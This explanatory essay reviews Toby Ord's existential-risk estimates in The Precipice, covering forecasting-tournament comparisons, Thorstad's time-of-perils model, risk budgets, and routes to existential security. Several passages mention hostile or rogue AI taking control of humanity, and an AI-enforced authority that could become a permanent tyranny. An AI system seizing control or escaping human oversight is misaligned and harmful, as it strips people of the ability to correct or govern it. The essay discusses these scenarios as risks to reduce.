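Shortly before the book's American publication in March 2020, Ord put the chance that our time is a hinge of history at about three-quarters, and said he hoped it wasn't.

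### What critics and forecasters make of the numbers

Kritika Maheshwari, reviewing the book in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, objects to the comparison with Russian roulette. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers has a 1 in 6 chance of firing whatever anyone believes, whereas Ord's figure measures the weight of his evidence and can change while the world stays the same. Maheshwari also repeats the philosopher Tim Crane's doubt that success at games such as Go makes general intelligence likely, since a game, unlike a conversation, has a defined goal.

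Jim Holt, in The New York Review of Books, worries that Ord's reasoning gives speculative threats such as rogue AI too much weight compared with harms already under way. Ord calls AI the most speculative of the major risks in the book. Holt also reports that in 1980 Sagan put the chance of extinction within a hundred years at 60 per cent, which Holt considers far too pessimistic. Humanity's survival since then does little to show whether Sagan was too pessimistic, because if his risk were spread evenly over the century, humanity would have had about a 66 per cent chance of reaching 2026, compared with 92 per cent at Ord's level of risk.

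The most systematic check on Ord's numbers is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and the rest were mostly specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group. Teams of superforecasters and experts then merged to debate and revise their forecasts, and finally saw the work of other teams. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked soon, they also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

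According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median expert gave 20 per cent and the median superforecaster 9 per cent.

Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, compared the superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk with Ord's estimates. For nuclear war they gave 0.074 per cent, close to his 0.1 per cent, and for natural causes their figure was a little under half of his. But Ord's estimate for AI is 26 times their 0.38 per cent, and his estimate for engineered pandemics is about 330 times their 0.01 per cent. They roughly agree about the older dangers, so almost all of the gap comes from the newer technologies that make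 Ord's total high.

Part of the gap comes from definitions. Ord counts unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia and looks ahead to 2120, while the tournament counted only extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. A world in which AI permanently ruled a billion people could count for Ord but not for the tournament. The disagreement remains even when people use the same definition. In a later Forecasting Research Institute project, 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI estimated the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put it at 20 per cent and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent.

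Participants barely changed their views after months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views when events were unlikely to prove them wrong. The experts were also not a neutral sample. According to figures quoted in the discussion of the institute's announcement, 42 per cent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. Ord helped to found the effective altruism movement. Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. But Hadshar points out that the superforecasters' advantage at this came from predicting each other's answers, perhaps because they are a small group who often talk.

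Early results don't show whether experts or superforecasters are better judges of long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that both groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that have resolved, and that accuracy had no significant correlation with views on long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025. This achievement also weakens the doubts about artificial general intelligence that Maheshwari repeated, though it doesn't show that such systems would be hostile.

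The tournament offers some support for the idea that the danger is temporary. Clancy reports that the experts' median estimates put the chance of an engineered germ killing more than 1 per cent of humanity at 1.22 per cent by 2030, 8 per cent by 2050 and 10.25 per cent by 2100. That averages roughly 0.15 per cent a year until 2030, 0.34 per cent a year in the 2030s and 2040s, and 0.05 per cent a year after that. The superforecasters' medians imply an annual risk that rises but then hardly falls. Subtracting medians is a crude way to estimate annual risk, and a pandemic that killed 1 per cent of humanity would fall far short of extinction.

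### What Ord has changed since 2020

In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord reviewed four of the largest risks. He gave no new numbers, saying that none of the risks had moved far from his rounded estimates.

Ord judged that climate risk had fallen. Emissions were heading for the lower half of the range that scientists had considered, partly because people had acted. Scientists had also narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme outcomes less probable. The lower emissions path reduced the danger itself, while the narrower warming estimate showed that the danger had been smaller than people feared. In a later comment on the forum version of *The Precipice Revisited*, someone who appears to be Ord cites unusually hot weather and other new evidence and says that "mixed" might be a better summary.

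Nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the last major treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals could not be renewed beyond February 2026. A foundation that supplied about 45 per cent of the funding for work on reducing nuclear risk had withdrawn. Ord had kept his original estimate low partly because he knew of no established way that a war with existing arsenals could cause extinction. A large build-up would weaken that reason.

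The news on pandemics was mixed. Scientists had produced several Covid-19 vaccines within a year, though most experts had expected the first to take at least two. New methods of detecting unknown germs and cleaning indoor air were also promising. But governments had spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, and AI could make it easier for people with less training to create one.

Ord also called the changes in AI mixed. Governments had begun to take the risk seriously, but competition between large companies had intensified. Language models had learned a great deal about human values from text, and they were not inherently agents (systems that act to pursue goals). Ord expected people to build agents from them, which companies have since done. Faster progress mainly affects the first part of his original calculation, the 50 per cent chance that people create something more intelligent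 than humanity this century. If that were now close to certain and the 20 per cent chance of losing control stayed the same, the AI estimate would double to 1 in 5. The total would then rise to about 27 per cent, treating the other rows as independent risks.

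## What would count as safety, and is there reason to expect it?

Ord calls the safe condition "existential security". In chapter 7 of *The Precipice* he defines it as a place where existential risk is low and stays low. MacAskill had used the phrase in a 2018 podcast interview to mean a position where extinction risk is close to zero, but Ord seems to have been the first to discuss the idea in detail.

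To reach safety, people have to preserve humanity's potential by dealing with immediate dangers and protect it by building lasting safeguards. They can do both at the same time. Ord compares the first to putting out the latest fire, and the second to making changes so that fires are no longer a serious threat. People don't need to foresee every danger, provided they take new ones seriously from the start.

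Security is the first of three phases in Ord's plan for humanity. In the second, the "long reflection", people are no longer in danger and take as long as they need to work out what kind of future would be best. In the third, they try to achieve it.

The philosopher Günther Anders thought no such safety was possible. In *Theses for the Atomic Age* (1962), he called the period that began at Hiroshima the last age, because the possibility of self-destruction can end only with the destruction itself. He thought people could at most keep postponing it. His argument is hard to dismiss, since people who dismantle every bomb will still know how to build one.

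### A budget for risk

Ord agrees with Anders that the risk will never reach zero. If it stayed at 1 per cent per century, humanity would last 100 centuries on average, only 5 per cent as long as it has survived already. But suppose that the risk starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by a tenth each century, to 0.9 per cent, 0.81 per cent and so on. The chance of surviving every century is then

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.46 per cent

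The separate risks add up to only 10 percentage points, however long the future is, and more than half of that falls in the first seven centuries. Ord calls such a total a risk budget, a non-renewable resource that people must share out over their whole future. So even if Anders is right that the possibility of self-destruction never goes away, humanity could still be likely to survive. The risk also need not keep shrinking for ever if it is small enough. One chance in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1 per cent over a trillion years.

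The 90 per cent figure depends heavily on the starting point. If the risk begins at Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 and shrinks at the same rate, the chance of surviving every century is about 17 per cent. Ord puts the chance that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe at about one in two. For a steady decline from 1 in 6 to match that estimate, the risk would have to fall by about a quarter every century.

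### Thorstad's challenge

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, asks how much good people do by reducing the risk if it never falls by itself. He extends a model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, though Adamczewski says that it is Ord's. Let each century that humanity survives be worth v, and let r be the chance of extinction in every century. The expected value of the future is

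v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

This is 4v if r is 20 per cent and 999v if r is 0.1 per cent. Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, for a total of v/r. The gain is therefore fr × v/r, or fv.

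The r cancels because a higher risk gives people more danger to remove but also leaves them a shorter future to save. Halving a risk of 20 per cent does as much good as halving a risk of 2 per cent, and even removing this century's risk completely gains only v. Cutting the risk by one percentage point, however, gains 0.05v when the risk is 20 per cent and 0.5v when it is 2 per cent, so someone who thinks the danger is high should value each point of reduction less. These gains are far smaller than Bostrom's totals, which assume later safety.

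More generous assumptions about value or effort raise the gain surprisingly little. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's 20 per cent risk by a tenth gains 4.5v. If the value of a century stays constant at v, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century from now on gains five-ninths of v. The gain also depends on how long a reduction lasts, since removing all risk for N centuries gains Nv. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to include such differences in persistence and more complicated patterns of risk.

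The gain becomes large if the risk itself falls. Let the danger last N centuries at r per century, and let the risk then drop to r_l for good. A safe future is worth V_safe = v(1 − r_l)/r_l, and the gain from cutting this century's risk is

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f r(1 − r)^(N−1) V_safe

The first part is always less than v, so any large gain has to come from the second. With r at 20 per cent and f at 10 per cent, the formula gives these values:

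| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1 per cent | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01 per cent | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

If existential risk is 20 per cent per century, humanity has about a 1 per cent chance of surviving twenty centuries, so it is unlikely to reach the safe period if the danger lasts long. Thorstad concludes that the risk must fall soon and by a large amount.

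How soon safety must come depends on whether the later risk stays fixed. At a fixed 0.01 per cent per century, a safe future lasts about 10,000 centuries on average, or a million years. If the later risk shrank as in Ord's example, humanity would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting the billion years for which the Earth should stay habitable. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then gain about 2,600v, even if the danger lasted twenty centuries. A continuing decline in risk can therefore make up for safety coming late, but assuming such a decline is an even stronger claim about the distant future.

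Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and existential risk, has replied to a similar argument by saying that it works only if we are nearly certain humanity will never reach a safe and stable state. He thinks the chance of reaching one is better than even, and a 50 per cent chance of a very long future gives an expected future half as long. But a long expected future is not enough to make reducing this century's risk very valuable. Suppose someone gives equal odds to a risk of 20 per cent in every century and a risk of 0.01 per cent in every century. Their expected future is about 5,000 centuries long, yet cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains only 0.1v in either case. The gain is large only if the risk may be high now and low later. Shulman's stable states would provide that combination, and even with a one-in-ten chance of reaching one, the expected gain would be about a tenth of the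 gain in the table.

### Which dangers can people leave behind?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk builds up for as long as people remain in some condition, as the risk from asteroids does for a species living on one planet. A step risk comes from a single transition and ends with it. When people feared that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, they feared a step risk, which passed within moments. The nuclear arsenals that followed created a state risk, the kind Anders had in mind.

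Bostrom treats creating superintelligent machines mainly as a step. Ord's estimates give a rough idea of how much safer people would be after taking it. Without AI, the combined risk in his estimates is about 9 per cent per century instead of 18. At that rate humanity would last about eleven centuries on average, so passing the largest step would not make it secure unless doing so also reduced the other dangers.

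State risks add up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous state. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, imagine a disaster that returned the world to its condition in 1924. The risk might be lower for a while, but people would then have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again. They would face less total risk by moving quickly to a safer state, if there is one. Speed doesn't help in the same way with steps, because if each new technology brings its own fixed chance of disaster, inventing them all sooner leaves the total risk unchanged.

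Ord suggests that the supply of such steps may be limited, because people might eventually reach a technological ceiling, after which no new inventions would bring new risks. *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad's later version of the argument in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, suggests the opposite. If today's technology made the risk high, the far more powerful technology of the future could make it higher still. Nobody knows how far away a ceiling is or what people would invent before reaching it. Reaching it would also end only the step risks, and people would still need a way to live with all the dangerous technologies they had already invented.

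### Wisdom and institutions

Sagan and Ord both think humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, so they hope greater wisdom will end the danger. Ord treats humanity as a single agent that could acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity even if individual people changed little. He also explains how a constant effort could keep lowering the risk. People who study the dangers, or found an institution to manage them, reduce the risk in later centuries as well as their own, so the benefits accumulate.

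Thorstad objects that neither author gives much reason to expect a dramatic growth in wisdom or explains how it would cut the risk from 20 per cent to 0.01 per cent, a two-thousandfold reduction. He uses unity as a test case. A country with a twentieth of the world's people that cares only about its own citizens ignores nineteen-twentieths of the harm from a global catastrophe. If it joined a united humanity, it would count at most twenty times as much harm, far short of two thousand.

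This calculation measures how much more people would care about the risk, but the risk itself could fall by more or by less. Countries build dangerous weapons partly because they fear each other, and a united humanity would lose that motive altogether. Thorstad's complaint about missing details is harder to answer, because Ord does not show that such unity is likely.

Thorstad also doubts that governments will become much more patient. Some governments have appointed commissioners to protect future generations, and others have tried citizens' assemblies. These reforms have increased attention to climate change, but voters may reject any government that is much more patient than they are.

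### Settling other worlds

Sagan wanted settlements on other worlds so that one disaster could not kill everyone. Thorstad accepts that settlements would greatly reduce natural risk, since asteroids are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But natural risk is a tiny part of Ord's total. Even if settlements also removed the risk from nuclear war, environmental damage and every kind of pandemic, Ord's remaining estimates would combine to about 15 per cent per century. Most of that risk comes from AI, and Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a few colonists on Mars would stop a machine able to take control of all life on Earth.

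Settlements on other planets could do more against pandemics than Thorstad allows. He imagines attackers who carry a germ to those planets, but a germ that escaped from a laboratory by accident might never leave the Earth. Colonists who live behind airlocks could also keep out a disease they knew about.

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who defends space settlement, argues that if nothing can travel faster than light, a civilisation spread over many light years could have years to prepare for a catastrophe approaching from another star. Thorstad replies that people will not spread that far for many millennia, and that at a risk of 20 per cent per century they would almost certainly be destroyed before then. Distant settlements might therefore help to keep the risk low, but people would first have to lower it by other means.

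### Buying safety

Thorstad rates an argument from economics among the best. In his first draft, Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, suggested that people are now advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. As they grow richer, each extra purchase matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they give up more consumption for safety. The risk would rise and then fall in an "existential risk Kuznets curve", named after a similar curve that some economists have proposed for pollution. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that catastrophe might still be unavoidable if the risk grew fast enough with the economy and research brought sharply diminishing returns.

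Thorstad has three objections to the draft. It treats consumption as the cause of the risk, whereas people who fear engineered germs and rogue AI blame technology. Safety research can itself be dangerous, as in Sagan's example of moving asteroids. And the result holds only if society divides its resources optimally, although each country would rather leave the cost of global safety to others.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner rebuilt the model and believe that it now withstands Thorstad's criticism. More advanced technology directly raises the risk, and a planner can lower it by giving up some of the consumption that the technology makes possible. At first the planner gives up nothing and the risk rises. Later, safety becomes worth buying and the risk falls. Two conditions decide whether humanity can survive indefinitely:

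- When technology advances, people must be able to lower the risk by keeping consumption at its old level and spending all the new capacity on safety.
- Each doubling of consumption must add less to welfare than the one before. If it adds the same amount, the risk still falls towards zero, but too slowly to prevent eventual catastrophe.

In their illustration, the risk is about 0.1 per cent per year today and starts to fall in about twenty-five years, and the chance of surviving for ever is 65 per cent. The risk falls much more gradually than in Thorstad's table, where it drops suddenly. Their formula gives a long-run decline of about 0.4 per cent per year, so the risk would take roughly eighteen centuries to reach 0.01 per cent per century. The chance of survival is still good because the starting risk is lower than Ord's and the decline never stops.

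The planner in this example discounts future welfare by 2 per cent per year, so people would not need to care much about the distant future to buy enough safety. This partly answers the worry about patience. The answer to Thorstad's third objection is weaker, because the real world has no single planner. In an online discussion of the first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter who appears to be Shulman argued that countries may spend heavily on war and dangerous technology because they fear falling behind or being conquered, however rich they are.

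In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is an argument against stopping growth, but it doesn't rule out that growth could be too fast.

### Leaving the problem to AI

Thorstad deliberately leaves out the proposal that advanced AI could end the danger, for example by helping a single authority manage every existential risk. Shulman relies on AI for some of his reasons to expect safety. He expects wealth and technology to protect people from natural disasters, cheap detection and sterilisation to stop engineered germs, and local production to help economies recover from disruption. He also expects AI that shares human aims to block AI that does not, and thinks it could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of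 years. Such enforcement would deal with Anders's problem, since people would still know how to make the bomb but could not get away with making one.

David Bernard, writing for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, breaks the case for this route into 18 premises and thinks it reasonable to give the whole case a low probability. If every premise were necessary and independent of the others, the conclusion would have a probability of 0.00038 per cent if each premise had a 50 per cent chance of being true, and 0.56 per cent if each had a 75 per cent chance. Bernard offers these figures only as an illustration, because the premises are not independent. For instance, an AI system powerful enough to prevent engineered pandemics would also be more likely to stop hostile AI.

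Many of the 18 premises concern other matters, such as whether future lives will be good and whether a larger population is better. Only five directly concern whether AI that shares human aims would make people safe:

- It can deal with the other existential risks.
- It can stop hostile AI.
- It keeps its aims indefinitely.
- Nobody uses it for evil ends.
- No unknown danger defeats it.

If we give each of these five a 75 per cent probability and still treat them as independent, the probability that all five hold is about 24 per cent. That is much better than 0.56 per cent, but it applies only if people manage to build such AI.

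Bernard also asks how much freedom people would have to give up for this protection. An authority that could prevent every misuse of technology would need to watch almost everyone, and it might be impossible to remove. If it turned out to be a tyranny, that would be another kind of existential catastrophe, even though humanity had avoided extinction.
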